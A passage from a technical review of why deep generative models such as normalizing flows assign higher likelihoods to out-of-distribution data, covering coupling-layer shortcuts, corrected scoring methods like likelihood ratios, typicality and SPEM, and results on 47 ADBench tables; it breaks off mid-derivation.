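The networks can represent a density that ranks the two datasets correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on FashionMNIST clothing and got an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST digits. They then trained it both to raise the likelihood of clothing and to lower the likelihood of digits. The AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1550 to −1562, so two models with nearly the same fit can rank the datasets in opposite orders.

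This training needs examples of the OOD data, and its effect does not reliably extend to other datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow that successfully separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA but still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### What a coupling layer learns

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the coupling layer, the building block of Glow and of RealNVP, an earlier flow for images. The layer splits its input $x$ into two parts, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and leaves $x_A$ unchanged. A neural network reads $x_A$ and predicts a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for every value in $x_B$. The layer then adds the shift and multiplies by the exponential of the log-scale:

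$$y_A = x_A, \qquad y_B = \left(x_B + t(x_A)\right)\odot e^{s(x_A)} .$$

The layer is easy to invert because $y_A$ equals $x_A$, so $y_A$ gives the same shift and scale. Its log-determinant is the sum of the log-scales, $\sum_i s_i(x_A)$. Later layers swap the roles of the two parts so that every pixel eventually changes.

During training, the network can increase the likelihood by predicting large scales. But a large scale also magnifies whatever remains of $x_B$ after the shift, and the Gaussian density at the output penalizes large values, so a large scale helps only if $-t(x_A)$ closely predicts $x_B$. A flow therefore gives an image high likelihood when it can predict one part of the image's pixels from the other.

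Suppose a layer predicts that the second of two neighbouring pixels equals the first, and multiplies the difference by a scale of 20. If the pixels are 0.60 and 0.62, the output is $(0.62 - 0.60)\times 20 = 0.4$. The Gaussian log-density at 0.4 is −1.0 and the log-scale is 3.0, so the second pixel contributes 2.0 nats. If an edge runs between the pixels and the second is 0.90, the output is 6 and the contribution is −15.9 nats. The calculation is the same whether the pixels belong to a frog or a house number.

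When the scale matches the typical size of the prediction error, halving the error adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats per value to the log-likelihood. Glow scored SVHN about 0.75 nats per value higher than CIFAR-10. In this simplified picture, that gap would arise if the flow's prediction error on SVHN were slightly less than half its error on CIFAR-10.

The standard design arranges the two parts in a checkerboard pattern, so each predicted pixel has known neighbours on every side. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the shifts and scales inside a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST. The network predicted the missing pixels of MNIST digits as well as those of clothing, and the scales were largest in backgrounds and other patches of a single colour. The outlines of the digits remained visible in the final output, which should look like noise.

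Flows can also use information other than neighbouring pixels. In another flow, trained only on images of clothing, each layer predicted one half of the image from the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected, but the second and third predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. The flow could not have learned from clothing how to predict the top of a digit from its bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues infer that the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it.

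They then made both shortcuts harder. One change divided the image into quadrants and predicted each from the previous one, so that information had to pass through several layers before returning to the same quadrant. Clothing then had a higher average likelihood than digits. The other change added a narrow layer of 10, 50 or 100 values to the prediction network. Narrower layers lowered the likelihood of digits, while the likelihood of clothing barely changed across these widths. With either change, a flow trained on faces still gave SVHN a slightly higher likelihood than faces. These results confirm that the shortcuts contribute to the reversal, but making them harder did not remove it for faces.

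Lu and colleagues provide more recent evidence for the role of the scales. They split Glow's log-likelihood for each CIFAR-10 image into the Gaussian term and the log-determinant. The full log-likelihood had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the log-determinant and only 0.59 with the Gaussian term. But Nalisnick and colleagues also found a reversal in a flow whose determinant was constant, so the log-determinant isn't essential to it. In such a flow, good predictions leave smaller outputs, which have a higher Gaussian density.

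Lu and colleagues also added faint noise to SVHN, which raised its pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Glow then ranked SVHN below CIFAR-10. Pixel variance alone therefore cannot explain SVHN's original advantage, although the second-order approximation of Nalisnick and colleagues suggests that it would. The noise makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, but it also raises the entropy, as in Kim and Yoon's experiment, so the result fits both accounts.

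### Features that all photographs share

If flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, then flows trained on different photographs should rank images similarly by likelihood. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and one million images sampled from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection. The likelihoods from any two of these models had a rank correlation above 0.96. The model trained on the broad collection reached 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, almost as good as the 3.40 reached by the model trained on CIFAR-10.

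Simple features reproduced most of this ranking. For each pixel, Schirrmeister and colleagues took the difference from the average of its surroundings, estimated how common that difference was, and summed the logarithms of these estimates over the image. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood. Small flows limited to separate patches of 8 × 8 pixels had a correlation above 0.95.

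They also tested whether an image's subject affects its likelihood. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another, and the result looked like the image that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with that of the image that supplied the phases.

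One experiment tested how much the architecture contributes by replacing Glow's convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, with fully connected ones, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Trained on FashionMNIST, the convolutional flow reached 2.9 bits per dimension and an AUROC of 0.15 against MNIST. The fully connected flow fit the data worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension (a difference of about 1,000 nats per image), but its AUROC was 0.81. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of convolution, because the fully connected flow also had a quarter as many steps and kept some of its random initial weights fixed.

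Convolution cannot be the whole cause, since reversals also occur in a model without it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports that, with SVHN as OOD data, a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels had an AUROC of 0.02 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 after training on CelebA, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for PixelCNN++. The paper presents this as a reason to doubt that the failures show a defect specific to deep models. The result shows that correlations between pixels are enough to produce a reversal, but a correct density might still succeed, because a single Gaussian is a poor density for photographs.

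Density models can also assign higher likelihoods to simpler inputs in data other than images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports this for models of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Artificially smoothed recordings received higher likelihoods than the original test recordings, and the most heavily smoothed received the highest. Segments with flat channels also scored high.

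### Densities of embeddings

Kirichenko and colleagues next removed the pixels. They passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept its embedding, a list of 1,792 numbers that reflects what the image shows. They trained RealNVP on the embeddings of one dataset and scored the other two. The AUROCs reported by Kirichenko and colleagues were:

| Training data | OOD data | Pixels | Embeddings |
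|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | >0.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | >0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | >0.99 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | >0.99 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.99 | >0.99 |

All the reversals disappear, although CIFAR-10 and SVHN are still poorly separated. The embeddings have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimensionality alone does not explain the failure on pixels. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because replacing pixels with embeddings removes the local correlations that flows exploit and also changes the entropies of both datasets.

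Diffusion models show the same contrast. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* reports that the reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN disappears on features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. How useful a density of embeddings is depends on the encoder. In a larger test with ImageNet as the training data and four other image collections as the OOD data, the average AUROC was 0.93 with features from DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, but 0.64 with features from MAE, another such encoder. With MAE features, the nature photographs of iNaturalist produced a reversal, with an AUROC of 0.41.

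In the same work, many diffusion models were trained on DINOv2 features with randomly chosen depths, learning rates and training times. Those that fitted held-out ImageNet features better also detected OOD images better. On pixels, by contrast, the fully connected flow fitted worse but had the better AUROC. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) calls likelihood-based models surprisingly brittle at OOD detection and avoids the issue by scoring its own model with the typicality test.

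### Telling a correct density from a wrong one

Changing the training data is one way to tell the explanations apart, because a correct density would change with the data. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on the tenth of the CIFAR-10 training photographs that the original model gave the lowest density. A correct density for these busy photographs should no longer favour smooth ones, but the retrained model's ranking of the test images had a correlation of 1.00 with the original model's. An untrained Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained model's, so part of the preference comes from the architecture. For iGPT and PixelCNN++ the correlations between untrained and trained models were 0.03 and 0.02, so their preference came from training. PixelCNN++ was also an exception to the single-photograph result, with a correlation of only 0.13. On the whole, these experiments are the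 best evidence that the learned densities are wrong.

A flow is the exact density of its own samples, even if it is the wrong density for photographs. Kamkari and colleagues' FashionMNIST flow assigned lower density to its own samples than to OOD images, so for data drawn from that flow, the reversal occurs without any error in the density. This shows that a correct density can fail on data as complicated as images, but not that the correct density for real photographs would fail.

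Fit on held-out photographs is a weak test of whether entropy or model error causes the reversal. If the reversal remains after the fit improves, the cause may be entropy or an error in a region that holds almost no probability. Samples are no more informative, because under either explanation the model would almost never generate a house number.

The two causes can also act together on the same pair of datasets. Under a correct density, the divergence term in the likelihood gap may be very large for house numbers. A flow that predicts their pixels well makes this term much smaller, so the difference in entropy can outweigh it.

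In Schirrmeister and colleagues' measurements, Glow models trained separately on each dataset reached 2.07 bits per dimension on SVHN (house numbers) and 3.40 on CIFAR-10. If these figures are close to the true entropies, SVHN's entropy is about 1.33 bits per dimension lower. The model trained on the broad collection reached 2.34 on SVHN, only 0.27 bits worse than the model trained on SVHN alone, and it was 0.01 bits worse than the specialised model on CIFAR-10. The gap between its scores for the two datasets is therefore 0.27 − 0.01 − 1.33 = −1.07 bits per dimension.

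A correct density of CIFAR-10 would rank house numbers lower on average only if the divergence exceeded 1.33 bits per dimension, or about 4,090 bits per image. The divergence would be infinite if there were no overlap, as Zhang and colleagues assume. If instead a share $\delta$ of the photographs were house numbers like those in SVHN, the correct density at a house number would be at least $\delta$ times its density under SVHN. The divergence would then be at most $\log_2(1/\delta)$ bits, which is 40 bits for one house number in a trillion photographs. House numbers could rank lower on average only if the share were below about $10^{-1230}$, or about $10^{-123}$ if the true entropy difference were ten times smaller. No dataset could show whether the share is that small or exactly zero.

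## Do corrected likelihood scores solve the problem?

From 2019 onwards, researchers tried to repair the likelihood score without first settling what causes the reversals. Most kept the trained density model and changed the score they computed from it. These corrections usually rank house numbers as more unusual than photographs. But when Kim and Yoon tested several of them on the same flows in 2026, some did worse than the plain likelihood on pairs of datasets that it had separated almost perfectly.

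### Dividing by a second likelihood

A laboratory can identify bacteria by classifying fragments of their DNA, but many fragments come from bacteria that nobody has described yet. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a density model on 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016, using fragments of 250 letters. The AUROC of the log-likelihood was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, so a fragment from an unfamiliar class could receive a high likelihood because of its letter frequencies alone.

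They therefore trained a second model, the background model, on copies of the training sequences in which they had replaced random letters. In most experiments, replacing 10% to 20% of the letters worked well. The corrected score is the log of the likelihood ratio,

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_0(x),$$

where $p_0$ is the density under the background model and a low score suggests an OOD input. The method assumes that an input consists of a background part and an informative part, which vary independently. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

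For example, a fragment might have 40 background positions and 4 positions where the training bacteria typically have a particular pattern. At background positions, both models give G and C a probability of 0.4 each and A and T 0.1 each. At pattern positions, the trained model gives the expected letter 0.7 and every other letter 0.1, while the background model gives each letter 0.25. A familiar fragment has 32 G or C letters and 8 A or T letters in its background, followed by the correct pattern. A foreign fragment has only G and C in its background and the wrong letter at all four pattern positions.

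| | Familiar fragment | Foreign fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, $\log p$ | −49.2 | −45.9 |
| Background model, $\log p_0$ | −53.3 | −42.2 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 4.1 | −3.7 |

The raw likelihood ranks the foreign fragment higher by 3.3 nats because its common background letters raise the score more than the wrong pattern lowers it. The ratio ranks the two correctly.

This works only because the background model in the example has lost the pattern and kept the letter frequencies. Random replacement affects both. If we replace 20% of the letters and the background model fits the noisy sequences exactly, it assigns a probability of 0.36 each to G and C, 0.14 each to A and T, 0.58 to the expected pattern letter and 0.14 to every other pattern letter. The ratio is then 1.4 for the familiar fragment and 2.9 for the foreign one, so the order is wrong again.

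Ren and colleagues tuned the background model's noise rate and its penalty on large network weights using other OOD data, from 60 classes of bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. The AUROC on the newest bacteria rose to 0.755, or 0.732 without the penalty. The gains on images were much larger. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for clothing against digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The tuning data for these tests were also OOD images, but from different datasets than the test images. Ren and colleagues report that simulated OOD data can be used for tuning instead when no real examples exist.

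Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the background model with an ordinary file compressor. Their score is

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the image after lossless compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. High values suggest an OOD input. A compressor that needs $L$ bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of $2^{-L}$, so $S$ is also a likelihood ratio. It needs no second round of training, but it assumes that the compressor encodes foreign images better than the trained model does, and familiar images worse.

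Correcting for complexity with FLIF, a modern image compressor, raised the AUROC of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.621 to 0.863 for CelebA. The choice of compressor can matter a great deal. For a Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The result of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may partly reflect the difference between images the model trained on and images it did not, because Serrà and colleagues used training images as the in-distribution examples. CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against those training images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later adapted the complexity correction to diffusion models.

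Both scores remove the entropies from the gap between the two averages. Applying the decomposition of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem to each likelihood and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\mathrm{LLR}] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathrm{LLR}] = \left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)\right] - \left[\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\right].$$

A concentrated OOD distribution no longer has an automatic advantage. The ratio also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because an invertible change of features multiplies both densities by the same factor. A laboratory value and its logarithm therefore give the same ranking, as long as the densities describe the same two distributions in both cases.

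However, the result now depends on how well the background model fits data nobody has seen yet. In the example of the two 100-dimensional Gaussians, adding Gaussian noise to the training records produces a background density $N(0, s^2 I)$ with $s > 1$. The log-ratio is then a constant minus $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/s^2)\|x\|^2$, so it ranks all records exactly as the raw likelihood did. Dividing by the background model cannot help here because it fits the foreign records worse than the original model does. With $s^2 = 2$, the divergence of the foreign data from the background model is 60.2 nats, compared with 31.8 from the training density.

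### Flagging values that are rare in either direction

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues needs no second model. For a single input, its score is

$$T(x) = \left|-\log p(x) - \hat{H}\right|,$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training records. The threshold comes from training-distribution records held out from the model. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test mainly for batches of inputs, but Serrà and colleagues also tried this single-input version. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845. For CelebA it lowered the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.458, and for another collection of faces from 0.646 to 0.472. The faces tended to have slightly low likelihoods, and the test discards the direction of the difference, which was the only useful information there.

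The test assumes that OOD likelihoods fall outside the usual range, but Nalisnick and colleagues found a counterexample in a Glow model trained on CelebA. Its likelihoods for faces, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked at nearly the same value, and the OOD images' average was closer to the training average than the held-out faces' average was. No threshold on distance from the training average could reject the OOD images and accept the faces.

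Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extended the idea to several statistics of a trained model, such as its likelihood and the separate terms that make it up. For each statistic $T_k$, they estimate how common each value is among the $n$ training records $x_i$, and then add the logarithms:

$$s(x) = \sum_k \log\left[\frac{1}{n h_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\left(\frac{T_k(x) - T_k(x_i)}{h_k}\right)\right].$$

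Here $\phi$ is a smooth bump-shaped function, such as a Gaussian, and $h_k$ sets its width. A low total suggests an OOD input. Adding the logarithms treats the statistics as independent, so Morningstar and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws one boundary around the joint values. They had hoped to use a theoretical bound to identify the most informative statistic in advance, but the bound's values were indistinguishable for several statistics, so they combined the statistics. They tested the method on Glow and VAEs and report better results than other detectors that use neither labels nor OOD examples.

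Adding statistics gives an OOD distribution more ways to look unusual, but the method can detect it only if it produces values that are rare in training. In the previous section's example of two laboratory values, the product $x_1 x_2$ detected the new group when used directly as a score, because both values always have the same sign in that group. The same product gives an AUROC of 0.5 when used as a statistic in this method. Products in the training data are symmetric around zero, so a positive product is as common as a negative one of the same size, and no single patient in the new group has a rare value.

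### Measuring the fit around one input

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) observed in *Likelihood Regret* that the ratio and complexity scores work less well for VAEs. One likely reason is that a VAE's likelihoods lie closer together. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 and SVHN differed by 1.40 bits per dimension under Glow but by only 0.49 under a VAE.

Their alternative keeps the decoder fixed and optimises the encoder's proposed distribution $q(z \mid x)$ for one test input until the lower bound on its log-likelihood stops rising. If $\mathcal{L}(x; q)$ is the bound, the likelihood regret is the improvement:

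$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{q}\,\mathcal{L}(x; q) - \mathcal{L}(x; q_\phi),$$

where $q_\phi$ is the encoder's original proposal and the maximum runs over Gaussian distributions of the same form. The method assumes that the encoder is nearly optimal for familiar inputs and clearly worse for foreign ones. With this score the AUROC rose from 0.165 to 0.999 for clothing against digits, and from 0.161 to 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The price is a separate optimisation for every input.

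Each bound is $\log p(x)$ minus the error of its proposal, so subtracting one bound from the other cancels $\log p(x)$ and leaves only the encoder's avoidable error. A high density for house numbers therefore doesn't affect the score. But a better encoder can weaken the detector. In PPCA, the exact posterior is a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of the record, so a linear encoder can match it everywhere. The regret would then be zero for every patient, however unusual.

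Kamkari and colleagues kept the likelihood and added a second threshold. Their method flags an input if

$$\log p(x) < \tau_1 \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{LID}(x) < \tau_2 .$$

The local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the number of independent directions in which the model's data vary around $x$. In the example of a thin sheet and a thinner thread, the LID is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread at any scale larger than their thickness. A threshold between 1 and 2 therefore flags the points on the thread despite their high density.

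Kamkari and colleagues report that the two thresholds together clearly outperformed the likelihood alone. How to estimate the dimension is less settled. For diffusion models, they used an estimator whose values for images differ greatly from those of established estimators, and they suggest that the method still works because only the ranking of the dimensions matters. The method also requires foreign inputs to lie where the dimension is lower. The two Gaussians do not meet this condition, because the training density has 100 dimensions everywhere, including the small region that the foreign records occupy.

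### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon corrected SVHN's ranking in an earlier experiment by adding noise only to the SVHN images, but a real detector has no labels showing which images are out of distribution. Their four-step method from February 2026, semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM), therefore adds noise to every image, and more to those that look less like the training data.

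1. Train a flow on the in-distribution images.
2. Pass the training images through a ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store their embeddings. Values above the 90th percentile are cut off at that level.
3. For a test image, find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its embedding and any stored one.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to every pixel value and use the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image as the score.

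Kim and Yoon set $\alpha$ to 0.4 in their main experiments. An image with similarity 0.95 then receives noise with standard deviation 0.02, and one with similarity 0.70 receives 0.12.

They also derive a lower bound on the expected likelihood gap when noise of variance $\sigma^2$ reaches only the OOD data:

$$\tfrac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_\theta).$$

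For the two Gaussians in 100 dimensions, this equals $50\ln(0.25 + \sigma^2)$. It is positive when $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.75, where the noise makes the foreign records as spread out as the training records. If the training records receive noise too, the variance of the foreign records' noise must exceed that of the training records' noise by more than 0.75. The method therefore depends on the encoder to give the two groups sufficiently different similarities.

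Kim and Yoon tested SPEM on ten pairs formed from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, CelebA, MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ran several older corrections on the same flows. Six of the pairs gave these AUROCs with ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks (the training data come first in each heading):

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | Fashion / MNIST | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | MNIST / Fashion |
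|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.972 | 0.964 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Complexity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.881 | 0.991 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.770 | 0.994 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Similarity only | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

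All three older corrections fix the reversal for SVHN, but each makes at least one other pair much worse. With Glow, the likelihood ratio lowered the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.992 to 0.108, and the complexity score lowered it to 0.527. A ratio removes the difference in entropy even where that difference helped the detector, which may explain these losses. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because the background model used a fixed noise rate of 20%, without the tuning that Ren and colleagues did, and the complexity score used PNG. FashionMNIST against MNIST also showed no reversal here, although earlier flows had failed badly on that pair.

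SPEM is consistently strong, but the likelihood appears to contribute little. In the last row of the table, the similarity $\lambda$ alone, with no density model, matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim that SPEM surpasses the similarity score.

They draw a broader conclusion from a variant that gives the flow only the noise, without the image. It performed about as well as SPEM, and sometimes better, which they take as evidence that entropy determines the likelihood ranking more than image content does. But in this variant, the similarity alone determines how strong the noise is, and the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so the score is essentially a noisy measurement of the similarity. The variant's success confirms that flows respond to the amount of noise, but it does little to explain why they rank real photographs below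 house numbers.

To test whether the flow adds anything, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that separated the two datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.76. With SVHN as training data and the three other colour datasets as OOD data, SPEM reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow did improve on the random numbers. But the plain likelihood had reached at least 0.995 on the same three pairs, so combining it with the random numbers made detection much worse.

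SPEM also does poorly on changes that leave an image about as complex as before. On altered versions of MNIST digits, its AUROC was above 0.99 for fog and several kinds of noise but 0.62 for rotated digits and 0.70 for shifted ones. The similarity score had almost the same weaknesses. Results also depend on the encoder, and a larger one is not always better. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152.

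### What a table would have to provide

Ren and colleagues tested their ratio on images and DNA. The experiments described here for the complexity score, likelihood regret and SPEM all used images. Hospital records lack some of the structure these methods rely on.

A likelihood ratio needs a background model suited to patient data. In DNA, random letter replacements resemble mutations, but a table of patient measurements has no obvious equivalent. Adding noise to continuous measurements can leave the ranking unchanged, as the Gaussian example showed. Shuffling each column separately would instead preserve the distribution of every measurement but destroy the relations between them, so the ratio would respond to unusual combinations of values. It could miss a patient with one extreme value, because that value would be equally rare under both models. The hospital could tune the method on patient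 groups withheld for that purpose, much as Ren and colleagues used bacteria discovered in an intermediate period.

The complexity score needs a compressor suited to the data. Serrà and colleagues expect that suitable compressors exist for audio and text. Image compressors rely on neighbouring pixels being similar, whereas the order of columns in a table is usually arbitrary. The compressed size of a single record would also depend on how many decimal places the laboratory reports, which has nothing to do with how unusual the patient is.

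The typicality test and the density of several statistics are the easiest methods to transfer because they need only a trained density model and its training records. Researchers have already run the typicality test on tables, and the next section covers the results. Likelihood regret needs a VAE whose decoder can handle every type of column. Local intrinsic dimension applies to continuous features, and it is unclear how to count directions of variation in a column such as sex or type of admission.

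SPEM would need a pretrained encoder that places similar patients close together, even when they belong to groups absent from its training data. Training on ImageNet produces such an encoder for photographs because images share one format, but hospitals record different variables under different definitions. Gaussian noise also makes no sense for categorical columns. If a hospital had a good enough encoder, Kim and Yoon's results suggest that it could use the similarity directly, without the density model.

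## How often does the likelihood ranking reverse in tabular data?

Kirichenko and colleagues worked mostly with images, but the appendix of *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* covers two tables from particle physics. HEPMASS has 15 features after filtering and MINIBOONE has 50. Each record is either a signal event, the kind physicists are looking for, or a background event. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP flow on one class and treated the other as OOD.

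Models trained on background events had an AUROC of 0.84 on HEPMASS and 0.73 on MINIBOONE. Models trained on signal events had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.88, respectively. The likelihoods of the two classes overlapped considerably, but the OOD class had a lower average likelihood in all four tests. Neither dataset therefore shows the one-way reversal seen with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. According to the published paper, the features are higher-level than pixels.

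An AUROC of 0.71 is hard to interpret by itself. The flow may have missed a difference between signal and background events, or the events may resemble each other. Kim and colleagues raise this objection and point out that the experiment included no other detectors for comparison. Two tables are also too few to establish how common reversals are.

### Results on 47 tables

Kim and colleagues used all 47 tables in ADBench, a public collection of datasets with labelled anomalies, which avoids the suspicion that they picked favourable ones. They trained each detector on half of the normal records and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They repeated each run ten times and averaged the results.

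Their flow was NICE, an early and simple design. Its coupling layers shift values without rescaling them, so the determinant is the same for every record. The log-likelihood is then a constant minus half the squared length of the transformed record:

$$\log p(x) = c - \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x)\|^2 .$$

NICE can still reverse the ranking despite this simplicity. It could fit the standard Gaussian from the earlier example exactly by leaving the data unchanged, and would then rank data from the more concentrated Gaussian above data from the standard one.

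The 13 rival detectors were six older methods, such as local outlier factor, and seven neural networks. The table gives results for some of them, along with two variants of the flow detector. DRL and ICL are neural detectors that learn representations of normal records without estimating their density.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Average rank | Share of tables ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
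| NICE, likelihood | 0.858 | 3.74 | 6% |
| RealNVP, likelihood | 0.848 | 4.45 | 9% |
| DRL | 0.836 | 5.04 | 9% |
| ICL | 0.821 | 5.70 | 26% |
| NICE, typicality test | 0.818 | 5.83 | 30% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.817 | 6.11 | 26% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.772 | 7.13 | 45% |

NICE had the highest mean AUROC, 0.8575, and the best average rank. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one of the 47 tables, yeast (0.4652), and between 0.5 and 0.6 on four others. Only the yeast result is a likelihood reversal by the definition used for images.

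The typicality test lowered the mean AUROC from 0.858 to 0.818, whereas it would have helped if many anomalies had unusually high likelihoods. It made little difference or did noticeable harm on almost every table. Yeast was the exception, with an improvement of about 8%.

More flexible flows did not detect anomalies better than NICE. RealNVP, which can also rescale values, did slightly worse on every overall measure. The masked autoregressive flow trained stably on only seven of the tables, and NICE had the higher AUROC on five of those. On a table called glass, for example, NICE reached 0.887 and the autoregressive flow 0.768. Kim and colleagues leave open why the more expressive models do worse.

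Results on the Wilt dataset suggest that the flow, NICE, can find anomalies even when their individual values are not extreme. ECOD, which scores each value by how far it lies in the tails of its column, had an AUROC of only 0.39 on Wilt, where anomalies tend to have less extreme values than normal records. NICE still reached 0.91, so it probably used relations between columns that ECOD ignores.

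### When does a low AUROC count as a failure?

Kim and colleagues wanted to separate failures of the likelihood from tables that are difficult for any detector. They call a result "counterintuitive" if most rivals do better than the flow and all of those rivals do so by a clear margin. With $A_0$ for the AUROC of the flow and $A_1, \dots, A_k$ for those of the rivals, the two conditions are

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}\{A_i > A_0\} > \beta, \qquad \min_{i:\,A_i > A_0}(A_i - A_0) > \gamma .$$

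The image results easily meet this definition. In one published test of Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.064, while other kinds of detectors scored above 0.90.

For the tables, they first tried values of $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and values of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6. No table qualified under any combination, even when they compared the flow with only the older methods or only the neural ones. None could have qualified, because the smallest margin they tried was 0.3 and the largest lead of any rival on any table was 0.1663, for the neural detector DeepSVDD on yeast.

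The definition also lets a single rival decide the outcome, because it uses the smallest lead. Suppose the flow has an AUROC of 0.10, twelve rivals have 0.90 and one has 0.11. The smallest lead is 0.01, so the result would not count as a failure under any of the original margins. Kim and colleagues found that using the mean or largest lead instead changed nothing, but with margins of 0.3 or more, the switch could not have changed anything.

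A failure that all detectors share never counts, however severe. Yeast comes close to this case, since eight of the 13 detectors compared with the flow also had AUROCs below 0.5 and the best reached only 0.63. It is therefore reasonable not to attribute the failure to the flow in particular, but a user who relied on the warnings would still get a ranking worse than chance.

A result can also meet the definition without a reversal. If the flow had an AUROC of 0.60 and every other method had 0.95, the result would count as counterintuitive even though the anomalies usually had lower likelihoods. Kim and colleagues describe the definition as a practical criterion for meaningful failures and report the AUROCs below 0.5 separately.

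Their later check with smaller margins is more informative. No table qualified even at a margin of $\gamma = 0.002$. Lymphography was the first to qualify, once the margin fell below 0.001. Ten other methods did better than NICE on that table, but NICE had an AUROC of 0.975, which few people would call a failure.

The margin hardly matters. NICE ranked ninth or lower on only three tables (Lymphography and two breast-cancer tables, WBC and WDBC), and its AUROC was above 0.97 on all three. The conclusion that reversals are rare in ADBench therefore doesn't depend on the definition.

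### Does having fewer features prevent reversals?

Kim and colleagues offer two reasons why tables differ from images. One is that tables have fewer features. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Their argument extends the entropy decomposition from the two-Gaussian example. Suppose the features of the training distribution $P$ are independent, with densities $p_i$, and the model fits $P$ perfectly. Let $q_i$ be the density of feature $i$ in the OOD data. The expected gap in log-likelihood is then a sum over the $d$ features:

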